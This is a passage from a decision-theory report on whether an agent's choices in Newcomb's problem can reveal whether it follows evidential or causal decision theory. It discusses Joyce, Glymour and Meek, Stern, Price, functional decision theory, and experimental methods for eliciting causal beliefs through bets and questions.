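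The results are also hard to apply in practice. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, point out that the methods of Schenone and of Halpern and Piermont would require an impractically large number of choices. Ellis and Thysen's method assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit a causal model to data. All these methods also assume that people maximise expected utility, but Ambuehl and colleagues say real choices generally violate this assumption. Researchers therefore often ask people about their causal beliefs directly.

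### Why Joyce starts from belief as well as preference

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) proves a single theorem that can serve as a foundation for either EDT or CDT. He argues that the two rules share a theory of value and disagree only about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts. In both, the agent supposes that it performs an act and asks how good things would then be. An evidential agent supposes that it does in fact perform the act, while a causal agent considers what would happen if it did.

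The theorem starts from two rankings of propositions under various suppositions, one by how likely the agent finds them and the other by the agent's preferences. EDT follows if we add a condition that makes the likelihood ranking follow ordinary conditional probability. CDT follows if we add conditions that make that ranking express the agent's causal beliefs. The conditions that separate the two rules therefore apply to the likelihood ranking.

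Joyce gives two reasons for not deriving beliefs from preferences alone. He thinks it is a philosophical mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, and he finds that theorists who attempt the derivation have to make implausible demands on preferences. Brad Armendt, for example, based a theorem for CDT on a theory by Peter Fishburn that requires acts able to offset any event, however good or bad. One such act would have to make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity, and Joyce says no such act exists.

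Allan Gibbard's theorem for CDT adds two requirements about the agent's beliefs to Savage's axioms. The agent must be certain what each act would bring about in each state, and certain that its acts do not affect which state obtains. Joyce thinks it quite appropriate to appeal to beliefs here, although he objects to other features of Savage's theory. But anyone using the theorem to interpret an agent's choices would already have to know that the agent believed it had no influence over the states.

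Theorists usually formulate EDT in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's framework, where an agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts, by how good they would be as news. This ranking does not generally determine the agent's probabilities, even if an observer knows that the agent follows EDT.

For example, suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and values a full box at 1 and an empty one at −1. News that tells it nothing has value 0. Now multiply the probability of every proposition X by 1 + V(X)/2, and divide its value by the same number. The result is an agent that thinks the box has a 75 per cent chance of being full, and values a full box at 2/3 and an empty one at −2:

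| | Probability that the box is full | Value of a full box | Value of an empty box | Value of no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Transformed agent | 0.75 | 2/3 | −2 | 0 |

If every value in the original agent's ranking lies between −1 and 1, the two agents rank all propositions in the same order, because the change in utilities exactly offsets the change in probabilities. Savage's framework avoids this problem by letting the agent rank bets that attach any prize to any event, but Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions, whose probabilities and values cannot be varied independently. The switching ratio avoids the problem because the experimenter assumes she already knows how the agent values money.

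Joyce's ranking of likelihood also lets an observer tell the original agent from the transformed one, because the original agent finds a full box and an empty box equally likely, while the transformed one finds a full box more likely. If the agent's preference and likelihood rankings both satisfy Joyce's axioms, the agent's probabilities are unique.

### What could separate an agent from its twin

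An observer can learn something about an agent's rule from its choices if she has reason to think that some beliefs are rare. A causal agent with a switching ratio of 0.8 must have a credence of at least 0.8 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box. Few people who are sure they are the real participant would say they believed this. A causal agent needs a far smaller credence to take one box at the standard prizes.

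This makes a high switching ratio better evidence for EDT than a single choice of one box. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two rules equally likely. She expects 99 per cent of evidential agents and 30 per cent of causal agents to take one box at the standard prizes, so seeing an agent do so raises her credence that it follows EDT to 0.77. She also expects 80 per cent of evidential agents, but only 2 per cent of causal agents, to have a switching ratio of at least 0.8, so seeing such a ratio would raise her credence to 0.98. These figures depend on her assumptions about what causal agents believe, which she cannot confirm from the choices alone.

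She could also observe the agent in a different situation in which it should hold the same beliefs. Suppose a machine will pick one box or two for the agent. The predictor cannot foresee the machine's pick and has instead forecast what the agent would have chosen for itself. An evidential agent with R = 0.9 no longer regards the pick as evidence about the million, so it would pay up to 1,000 dollars for the machine to take both boxes. A causal twin that thinks taking one box makes the million be there, no matter who or what picks, would pay up to 799,000 dollars for the machine to take one.

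But another causal twin might think that only its own decisions influence the box, and it would agree with the evidential agent in both situations. The same is true however many situations the observer adds, because she can treat them all as one large decision problem. By the same proof, that problem also has a causal twin, though its beliefs may be much stranger. Further choices help her identify the rule only if she has some other reason to think the agent does not hold those beliefs.

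## Is the disagreement between the two rules itself a disagreement about causation?

So far, this report has treated EDT and CDT as rules that an agent can combine with any beliefs about causes. Some philosophers reject this, either because they think the disagreement between the rules is about whether a decision has causes of its own, or because they think an agent's causal beliefs are part of how it decides. If they are right, there may be no distinction between an agent's rule and its causal beliefs for an observer to find.

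Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. Both camps can use the evidential formula for V(A), but they take A to be different events, either the act itself, such as taking one box, or an intervention that brings the act about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, quotes a passage in which Glymour and Meek suggest that causal decision theorists and most of their critics disagree about "whether an action is an intervention", not about the principles of rational choice.

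### Conditioning and intervening on a graph

A simple causal graph of Newcomb's problem gives the agent a disposition towards one box or two, which influences both its choice and the prediction:

choice ← disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

The choice and the prediction are correlated because they have a common cause, although neither affects the other. An intervention on the choice is an additional cause that nothing else in the graph influences, and that fixes the choice whatever the disposition is. It therefore removes the arrow from the disposition to the choice:

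intervention → choice

disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes. Half are disposed to take one box and half to take two, and each person follows her disposition nine times in ten. The predictor reads dispositions perfectly and puts the million in the box for everyone disposed to take one.

| | Take one box | Take two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people with a one-box disposition (million there) | 450 | 50 |
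| 500 people with a two-box disposition (box empty) | 50 | 450 |

Of the 500 people who take one box, 450 find the million, so the probability of finding it given one-boxing is 0.9. Of the 500 who take both, 50 find it, so the probability given two-boxing is 0.1. These are the usual figures for a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate.

Now suppose that someone intervenes to make a randomly chosen person take one box. Her act is no longer a sign of her disposition, so the probability that she has a one-box disposition stays at 0.5:

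P(million | intervention to take one box) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The calculation for an intervention to take two boxes is the same. Putting both sets of probabilities into the evidential formula gives

| What the agent conditions on | Probability of the million: one box, two boxes | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | 0.9, 0.1 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| An intervention on its act | 0.5, 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

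The first row contains the usual EDT values, and the second contains the values CDT gives an agent with credence 0.5 that the million is in the box. If Glymour and Meek are right, people who take one box think their decision has causes that the predictor could detect, and people who take two think it doesn't. An observer could look for this belief, but there would be no separate decision rule for her to find.

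An agent may also be unsure whether it is intervening. Suppose its credence that it is intervening is q, whichever act it considers. With the figures in the table, its conditional difference is 0.8 × (1 − q). At the standard prizes, it therefore takes both boxes only if q is greater than 0.99875, so it must be nearly certain that its choice is free of earlier causes. Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that the most natural way of extending Glymour and Meek's framework to agents with partial confidence fails, and proposes a more general theory.

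### Whether an agent can believe that it is intervening

It is hard to see how anyone facing a nearly perfect predictor could reasonably be confident that she is intervening. As Stern points out, someone who thinks she is intervening must think the predictor cannot foresee her choice. But she knows that it reliably foresees the choices of people in her position, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

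Stern suggests that defenders of two-boxing can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she is not intervening, however likely she thinks it is.

This reply saves the recommendation to take both boxes, but it undermines the idea that the two camps differ in their beliefs about the agent's situation. Suppose two people both think it 99 per cent likely that their decision has causes the predictor detected. One includes this possibility in her calculation and takes one box, while the other leaves it out and takes both. Stern sees the remaining dispute as one about how to represent genuine agency. An observer explaining the two people's choices would find this dispute hard to distinguish from a difference in decision rule.

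Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, denies that a real choice has to be an intervention. In the example above, the predictor was sometimes wrong because people departed from their dispositions. Suppose instead that everyone follows their disposition and the predictor misreads it one time in ten. The probability of the million is still 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given two, but only the disposition now influences the choice, so no intervention is possible. People still have a decision to make. Schwarz adds that robots also face decisions, though almost nobody thinks their choices are exempt from prior causes.

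Even when something other than the agent's disposition can influence the choice, it may be of no use to the agent. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention because they are independent of the agent's disposition. But the agent can't control them, so it makes little sense for the agent to evaluate taking one box by supposing that a fluctuation has occurred.

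People may nevertheless treat their choices as uncaused while they deliberate. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that treating choices this way might be a kind of fiction, central to our practice of regarding ourselves as free. In experiments by Hagmayer and Sloman, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. But someone can treat her choices like interventions and still say, if asked, that they have causes.

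Price also argues that a deliberating agent cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could find out before choosing. If a participant learned that she had the one-box disposition and that everyone with it takes one box, she could prove the generalization wrong by taking both. This argument removes many apparent correlations between an act and earlier events, but not the correlation with the contents of the opaque box, because she cannot see inside until she has chosen.

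Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes how deliberation could weaken that correlation too. An agent that notices itself leaning towards one box takes this as evidence that the million is there. It then recalculates the value of each act, which may change its inclination and so give it further evidence. If its credences eventually include all the evidence its choice could provide, EDT agrees with CDT. Huttegger credits Brian Skyrms with showing that earlier versions of this argument do not reliably produce agreement. Huttegger's version covers more cases, but the rules can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

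### When an intervention is still evidence

An agent that is certain it is intervening may still treat its choice as evidence about things it does not affect. Schwarz gives an example of this problem, which he credits to Stern, and his numbers also work for the boxes. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, 90 per cent of people who intervene take one box, and 90 per cent of opaque boxes contain the million. On the other, both figures are 10 per cent. Either way, the choice and the contents are independent. But an intervention to take one box is nine times as likely on the hypothesis that most boxes are full, so it raises the agent's credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9:

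P(million | intervention to take one box) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(million | intervention to take two boxes) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The evidential formula now favours one box by $639,000, even though the agent is sure that it is intervening and that its choice does not affect the contents. A standard axiom of causal graphs, the Causal Markov Condition, implies that interventions are normally independent of whatever they do not affect. Stern argues that this axiom is plausible for objective probabilities but not for an agent's credences. An agent unsure which objective probabilities are correct has to average over them, and averaging can create a correlation that none of them contains.

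Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids the problem with a variant of Lewis's formula in which the dependency hypotheses are causal models. The agent calculates the expected utility of an intervention in each model, then averages the results, weighted by its unconditional credences in the models. In the example, the million has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever act the agent considers. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected payoff 1,000 dollars higher, but the two camps no longer use the same formula.

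In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep the shared formula by further restricting what counts as a genuine choice. If every hypothesis the agent takes seriously gives an option the same chance, choosing that option is not evidence for one hypothesis over another. In the example, if both hypotheses gave one-boxing a chance of 0.5, the probability of the million would stay at 0.5. Stern considers two ways to guarantee this. Agents might always know the chances of their own choices, or a choice might be genuine only if all the options have equal chances.

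Equal chances are the stronger requirement, and Stern thinks they could also help when an agent already has evidence about the results of its choice. He imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because the low weight is then less likely to come from a genetic condition. Intervening to smoke would not change the baby's genes, but it would be evidence that the baby does not have the condition, so the evidential formula can recommend smoking even if the woman would dislike it.

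Stern doesn't say definitively whether we should accept equal chances. The requirement seems too strong as an account of ordinary choice, because someone who hates coffee and is almost certain to order tea still chooses tea.

Schwarz thought that Stern's use of Lewis's formula made interventions unnecessary. The agent can consider two causal models, one in which the predictor is certain to have predicted one-boxing and one in which it is certain to have predicted two-boxing. The contents of the boxes are fixed within each model, so taking both is better even if the agent conditions on its ordinary act rather than on an intervention. The result is essentially Lewis's theory. In *IDT again*, however, Schwarz reports that Stern later persuaded him that the matter is not so simple.

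Hitchcock (2016) takes up another lesson of Glymour and Meek's paper, that CDT itself should be understood in terms of interventions. A causal agent can then remove the arrow into its choice as a step in calculating what the choice would bring about, without believing that the choice has no causes. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, maintains that one can regard the resulting probabilities as a kind of conditional probability. But the two rules differ even if both are written with conditional probabilities, because an agent that removes the arrow and an agent that keeps it can agree about everything in the original graph and still choose differently.

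### Intervening on the policy

An agent could also intervene further back in the graph. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a variable for the agent's policy, which determines how it acts in a given situation. The predictor's forecast depends on this policy. An evidential agent conditions on its choice and a causal agent intervenes on it, but an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on its policy. It asks how it would like every instance of its decision procedure to behave.

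Suppose the choice always follows the policy and the predictor reads the policy correctly nine times in ten. Intervening on the policy then changes both the choice and the prediction. Under FDT, a policy of taking one box is worth 900,000 dollars and a policy of taking two is worth 101,000, the same values that EDT gives the two acts. An agent with a switching ratio of 0.8 may therefore be following FDT. Such an agent could be certain that its act does not affect the box, because its calculation depends on what its policy affects. Spohn's argument for taking one box has a similar structure.

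FDT and EDT lead to different choices if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it. An agent that sees the million takes both boxes under EDT, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and under CDT, because its choice cannot affect them. Under FDT it takes only one box, because it evaluates policies without taking its observations into account.

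FDT also shows how a disagreement about causation can lead two agents with the same formula to different choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose an agent plays against a program with identical source code. If the agent thinks of an intervention on its policy as changing only its own copy of the code, its twin is unaffected, so it defects. If it thinks of the intervention as changing the code's behavior wherever it runs, its twin's policy changes too, so it cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call these the physical and logical notions of causation.

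### Causal belief as part of deciding

Price and Liu question whether agents have causal beliefs that are independent of how they decide. If A causes B, it is normally rational for someone who wants B to do A. On the objectivist view, it is rational to do A because A causes B. On the subjectivist view, which Price and Liu favour, A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A in order to get B.

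Price proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would give the outcome a different probability on the condition that she performed it. On this view, if the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about the prediction in this sense, it also causes the prediction, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. Someone who takes one box for this reason treats her choice as a cause of the million, even if she would not describe it that way.

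On Price's view, not every correlation counts as causation. If a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, Price thinks an agent who gives up smoking to avoid having the gene has misjudged the evidence. He imagines a device that randomly assigns people to smoke or not. Those assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as those assigned to smoke, and he thinks a deliberating agent should regard her own choice as she would a random assignment.

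The result of the same test depends on the kind of Newcomb predictor. A seer who foresees even random assignments would give the million to nearly everyone assigned one box, so Price recommends one box. A predictor that only reads dispositions would predict random assignments no better than chance. In the earlier example, people would find the million half the time whichever act the device assigned them, so on Price's view they should take two boxes. He says that semi-realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this second case.

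Price supports his view with an analogy to chance. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 100 dollars for correctly calling heads and 50 for correctly calling tails. Betting on heads is worth 50 dollars based on the chances, and betting on tails is worth 25. But the agent learns from a reliable crystal ball that the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time when they bet. Based on this evidence, heads is worth 1 dollar and tails is worth 49.50. Lewis thought that such evidence should override the known chances. Price argues that evidence should likewise take priority over ordinary ideas about causation, and he sees a tension between Lewis's view of chance and his defence of taking both boxes.

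Defenders of taking both boxes can point out that someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas someone who takes one box and finds the million would apparently have had 1,000 dollars more if she had taken both. Price rejects the second claim because, on his understanding of causation, the million would not have been there if she had taken both.

Price and Liu think objectivists face a dilemma. If objectivists define causation without referring to rational action, for instance by requiring causes not to come later than their effects, they have to explain why it is always rational to be guided by causation in that sense. If they instead define causation by what it is rational to do, they cannot use causal facts to settle what to do in Newcomb's problem, because people disagree about what is rational there.

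### Causal belief as belief about the world

This dilemma is a serious challenge to anyone who claims CDT is the correct rule, but it does not show that agents have no causal beliefs apart from their decisions. Someone can believe that the moon causes the tides without making any decision about the moon's position. She can also follow CDT without being able to justify it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the commonsense idea that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way would change E. Beliefs about what such a manipulation would do don't by themselves determine which formula to use when choosing, so two people could agree about what would happen if someone intervened on a participant's choice and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

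Price himself leaves room for such beliefs. He allows people to keep the ordinary notion of causation, on which the choice does not cause the prediction, if they accept that CDT then gives bad advice in some unusual cases. He thinks whether to do this or revise the notion is largely a matter of taste, since both lead to the same recommendation. But the difference matters to someone inferring an agent's beliefs, because a one-boxer who keeps the ordinary notion has a causal belief that her choice does not reveal.

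Consider an agent that has a switching ratio of 0.8 and sincerely says that its choice has no effect on the contents of the box. Suppose it is sure that it is the real participant and chooses between acts, not policies. An observer would interpret it differently depending on which view she held:

| View | Why the agent takes one box | What the observer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Glymour and Meek's proposal | It does not regard its decision as an intervention | That belief, but no separate rule |
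| Subjectivist view, with a revised notion of causation | It treats its choice as a cause of the million, despite what it says | How it deliberates, but no causal belief independent of that |
| Objectivist view | It treats its choice as evidence, and follows EDT if its report is accurate | Its causal beliefs and its rule, separately |

Price and Liu also suggest defining an agent's conditional credences by its choices, in a way that is neutral between EDT and CDT. If the agent's utility is proportional to money, the switching ratio measures the difference between two of these credences. On the subjectivist view with the revised notion of causation, there may be nothing further to discover, and an evidential agent and its causal twin could be the same agent described in two ways.

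On the objectivist view, the twins hold different beliefs. Any causal twin of an evidential agent with R = 0.9 has a credence of at least 0.8 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, while the evidential agent may give this zero credence. They could reveal the difference by answering questions about what affects the box, even when neither has a choice to make.

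## What independent evidence about causal beliefs would identify the rule?

An experimenter can identify an agent's rule by measuring its beliefs separately from its choice. She needs the agent's conditional difference (its belief about its choice as a sign of the million), its net causal credence (its belief about its choice as a cause of the million), and its switching ratio. If the agent wants only the money and is sure it is the real participant, its switching ratio equals its conditional difference under EDT and its net causal credence under CDT. So she can identify the rule only if the two beliefs differ and the switching ratio matches one of them.

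| Conditional difference | Net causal credence | Switching ratio | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | EDT |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | CDT |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Neither, without some further belief or desire |

The agent in the last row might be a causal agent with credence 0.29 that it is the predictor's simulation, since 0.29/0.71 is about 0.4. Or its utility might not be proportional to money.

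The experimenter should measure all three numbers in the same agent. In Sjölander's causal diagram of a related problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, an agent's decision rule can affect its model of what causes what. If causal and evidential agents tend to hold different causal beliefs, the average belief in a mixed group may not match what either type believes.

### Bets after the agent has chosen

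Suppose the agent has taken one box but has not opened it. The experimenter unexpectedly offers a ticket that pays one dollar if the million is there, and finds out the most the agent would pay for it. Neal points out that a participant's beliefs should change at this stage, because she now knows which act she performed. If the agent thinks the million is 90 per cent likely given that it took one box, the ticket is worth 90 cents to it under either rule. Buying the ticket doesn't change what is in the box or give the agent further evidence about it. The experimenter can therefore infer the agent's probability from the price without knowing which rule the agent follows.

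The conditional difference is the price after taking one box minus the price after taking two. Each run gives only one of these prices, and an agent that always takes one box at the standard prizes never gives the other. The experimenter can get both by setting K near the agent's switching point. If the agent switches when K is about $800,000, she can offer the ticket once with K at $790,000, when it takes one box, and once with K at $810,000, when it takes both. A causal agent that denies any influence switches at zero, so she would charge it a dollar for the second box in one run and put a dollar in that box in the other.

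The ticket should be a surprise, because an agent that expected a large bet on the contents would treat it as part of the stakes and might choose differently.

A dollar may also be worth less to an agent that has just won a million. Suppose an agent has 10,000 dollars in savings and its utility is the square root of its wealth. After taking one box, it is 90 per cent sure that it has won the million. It would still pay only 47 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it has won, because an extra dollar would then be worth about a tenth as much to it. An experimenter who treated this price as the agent's probability would badly underestimate its confidence. She can avoid the problem by using tickets for a single-prize lottery instead of money, both in the boxes and for the bets.

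### Bets when a coin decides the act

The experimenter can measure the net causal credence by taking the choice away from the agent. The predictor forecasts what the agent would choose for itself and fills the boxes. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide which act the agent must perform, and she offers the ticket before anyone opens the opaque box.

Because the coin decides the act, the act is no evidence about the forecast. If the agent pays more for the ticket after the coin makes it take one box than after the coin makes it take two, it must think the act influences the contents. The difference between the two prices, in dollars, is its net causal credence, because its credence that the million is there whatever it does raises both prices equally.

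Neal describes a story in which smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but the difference disappears when researchers randomly assign people to smoke or not. The ticket prices show what result the agent would expect from a similar trial with the boxes.

The two prices need not be 50 cents to be equal. If an agent knows it would have taken one box without the coin, and believes the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, it will think the million is 90 per cent likely to be there even after the coin makes it take both boxes. It will therefore pay 90 cents whichever way the coin lands.

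The method depends on the agent believing that the predictor could not foresee the coin toss, since otherwise a forced act would be evidence about the box's contents. A coin toss is also better than the experimenter's choice, because the agent might suspect that the experimenter has looked in the box.

Even with a trustworthy coin, the method can fail if the agent believes that only its free decisions influence the forecast. It might agree with Spohn that its own decision causes the forecast, but see no reason to think a forced act would. It would then pay equal prices for the bets after forced acts, even if it were certain that freely choosing one box would bring about the million. The bets would make this causal agent look like an evidential one, so the experimenter also has to ask what the agent thinks its free choices affect.

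### Asking the agent what causes what

The experimenter should ask the agent whether choosing differently would have made the contents of the box different, or would only have been a sign that they were different. If she instead asks what would have been in the box had the agent chosen differently, an evidential agent may reason back from the different choice to a different forecast and say that the million would have been missing.

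Ambuehl and colleagues review three ways of finding out what people believe about causes: asking for numbers, a description in words, or a drawing. To get numbers, a researcher asks how likely an outcome would be if someone set a variable to a particular value. This method makes the fewest assumptions about how people think, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables, and a question can draw attention to a causal path that the person would otherwise have ignored. Newcomb's problem has few variables, so the number of questions is manageable. Suggestion is a bigger risk. Someone who had never thought about influencing the past might give it a credence of 0.01 just because the experimenter mentioned it, and at the standard prizes that is enough to make a causal agent take one box.

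Verbal descriptions are closest to how people normally talk about causes, but are hard for researchers to interpret. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study by Andre and others in which respondents explained a rise in inflation and two assistants turned each answer into a causal graph. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77 per cent of the time, but their whole graphs matched for only 51 per cent of the answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other produced the same graph only 21 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness for studying Newcomb's problem, because any influence the agent has on the money would be indirect, through the forecast.

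Causal graphs are quick to draw and look complete, but people drawing them may not understand that a missing arrow rules out direct influence, while an arrow only allows for it. An ordinary graph also can't show uncertainty about whether an arrow belongs in it, so an agent with credence 0.1 that its choice affects the forecast must either draw the arrow or leave it out.

In a 2025 experiment that the review reports, Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang had participants interact with a system of three binary variables for 100 rounds. Participants then stated how likely each outcome would be under various interventions and drew a graph of the causes. The stated probabilities predicted participants' choices well, but the graphs predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities.

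A weighted average of causal graphs also fitted the stated probabilities about three times more closely than it would have fitted random answers, but it left much of the variation unexplained. The fit is encouraging for the test because Lewis's formula describes an agent that divides its credence among several causal hypotheses.

*A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) also compared drawings with questions about interventions, using common artifacts. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the questions produced beliefs closer to the true structure, though this conclusion depends on extremely strong assumptions. An experimenter studying Newcomb's problem should therefore ask for numbers, and use a drawing at most to check that the agent has understood the set-up.

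In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a larger experiment with a planned sample of 1,080 people. It collects the causal effects participants state, the graphs they draw, their choices, and the amounts they would pay or accept in a decision with higher stakes. The analysis plan includes two kinds of task in which the participant's act has no effect on the outcome that determines her pay. In one, the act and the outcome both influence a third variable. In the other, the outcome influences a signal that the participant sees before she acts.

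These tasks can show whether people act on mistaken beliefs about causes, but they are not designed to separate EDT from CDT. In both tasks, the participant's act is not evidence about the outcome, given what she knows when she chooses. If her beliefs are accurate, her conditional difference and net causal credence are both zero, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act. A Newcomb experiment could use the same measurements, but it would need a predictor that made the act evidence about the outcome.

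### Asking the agent whether it may be a simulation

Questions are also better than bets for measuring self-locating credence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose that at each awakening the experimenters offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails.

Beauty will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails, whether she follows CDT and gives tails a credence of two thirds or follows EDT and gives tails a credence of one half. In the EDT case, buying the ticket is evidence that she buys it at every awakening, so she expects to gain twice if the coin landed tails and lose once if it landed heads. At a price of x dollars, she breaks even when 2(1 − x) = x, so x is 2/3. A bet meant to measure a belief therefore gives the same result for two agents with different beliefs and different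 rules.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives conditions under which nobody can offer Beauty a set of bets that guarantees a loss if she follows CDT and has a credence of two thirds in tails. She must know in advance which bets she will face, her bets must not affect later awakenings or the outcomes of other bets, and she must face the same bet whenever her situation seems the same.

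These conditions don't make an evidential agent's bets any easier to interpret. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) considers an evidential Beauty who wakes in rooms of different colours. She could avoid a guaranteed loss by assuming that what she does in a white room is no evidence of what she does in a black one. But in the paper's example, a neurological examination has shown her that the room's colour doesn't influence how she decides, so the assumption is unreasonable. An experimenter who doesn't yet know the rule should therefore ask the agent how likely it thinks it is to be the copy.

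Asking people what they believe may work about as well as a more elaborate method. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study in which Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared plain, unpaid questions with payment schemes designed to make honest answers the most profitable. The payment schemes did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantage.

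### One agent in numbers

Suppose the possible prize M is a million dollars, and an agent responds as follows:

| Situation | What the agent does | Its price for the one-dollar ticket |
|---|---|---|
| K = 790,000, free choice | Takes one box | 90 cents |
| K = 810,000, free choice | Takes both boxes | 10 cents |
| K = 790,000, coin requires one box | Takes one box | 90 cents |
| K = 790,000, coin requires two boxes | Takes both boxes | 90 cents |

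The agent also says that it is certain to be the real participant and that its free choice has no effect on the contents.

The agent's conditional difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its net causal credence is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. It switches when K is about 800,000 dollars, so its switching ratio is about 0.8. This matches the conditional difference, so the agent follows EDT. A causal agent with the same beliefs would take both boxes even if the transparent box held only one dollar.

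If the last price in the table were 10 cents instead of 90, the agent's net causal credence would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as its conditional difference. Both rules would then predict that it switches at 800,000 dollars, so changing the prizes could not show which rule it follows. The agent would also have to withdraw its statement that its choice has no effect, unless it distinguishes free acts from forced ones.

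Measurement error can have the same result. If each ticket price might be off by 5 cents, each belief might be off by 0.1. A conditional difference of 0.8 and a net causal credence of 0.7 would then be too close to tell apart, but 0.8 and 0 would not.

The prices in the table rule out CDT, but not functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent evaluates policies rather than single acts. An FDT agent could give every response in the table, including denying that its act affects what is in the box. The experimenter could distinguish an FDT agent from an evidential agent by making both boxes transparent, because the two agents make different choices from each other when they can see the million.

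### Changing how the predictor works

The experimenter can also keep the predictor's accuracy at 0.9 and change what the agent believes about the predictor's method. In one version, the predictor uses statistics about groups of people. In the other, it runs a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from its own situation. An evidential agent should take one box in both versions if K is 500,000 dollars. A causal agent should take both boxes in the statistics version and one box in the simulation version.

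Neal explains how the statistical version could work without any unusual technology. The predictor sorts people into categories, using facts such as place of birth, height, education and brain volume. For each category, it needs to know the share w of the population that belongs to it and the share q of its members who take one box. It then forecasts one box for members of that category with some probability p. Its accuracies for the two acts are

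Accuracy for those who take one box = Σ pqw / Σ qw

Accuracy for those who take two boxes = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w

where each sum runs over all the categories. The predictor chooses its values of p to make the two accuracies equal.

In the simplest case in which the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, people fall into two categories of equal size. Ninety per cent of people in the first category take one box, as do 10 per cent of people in the second. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the first category and two boxes for everyone in the second.

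A predictor can use group membership to make accurate forecasts even when few people take one box. In one of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 per cent take one box, and nobody outside it does. If the predictor forecasts one box for 94 per cent of that category and two boxes for everyone else, it is right for 94 per cent of those who take one box and 94 per cent of those who take two. But most people for whom it forecasts one box take two.

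The hard part is finding out how often each category takes one box. Neal doesn't trust answers to hypothetical questions, because people often act differently when the situation is real. His predictor therefore deceives a preliminary sample by telling them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants, and watches what they do. If their choices would not allow that accuracy, it starts again with a new sample and a lower figure. Neal thinks it possible but unlikely that no useful figure would ever match people's behaviour. An experimenter would have to repeat the process for each value of K, since people's choices depend on the prizes.

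EDT recommends one box only if the participant does not know how the predictor treats her own category. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A participant knows that the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but not whether it uses church membership, library records or bowling scores. She can therefore believe that her choice and the forecast have common causes without being able to work out the forecast.

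In the simulation version, suppose the copy chooses as the real participant does nine times in ten. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be either one, and wants the real participant to do well. With M at a million dollars and K at 500,000, the recommended acts and their leads in dollars are:

| Predictor's known method | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | One box, by 300,000 | Two boxes, by 500,000 |
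| Simulation | One box, by 450,000 | One box, by 250,000 |

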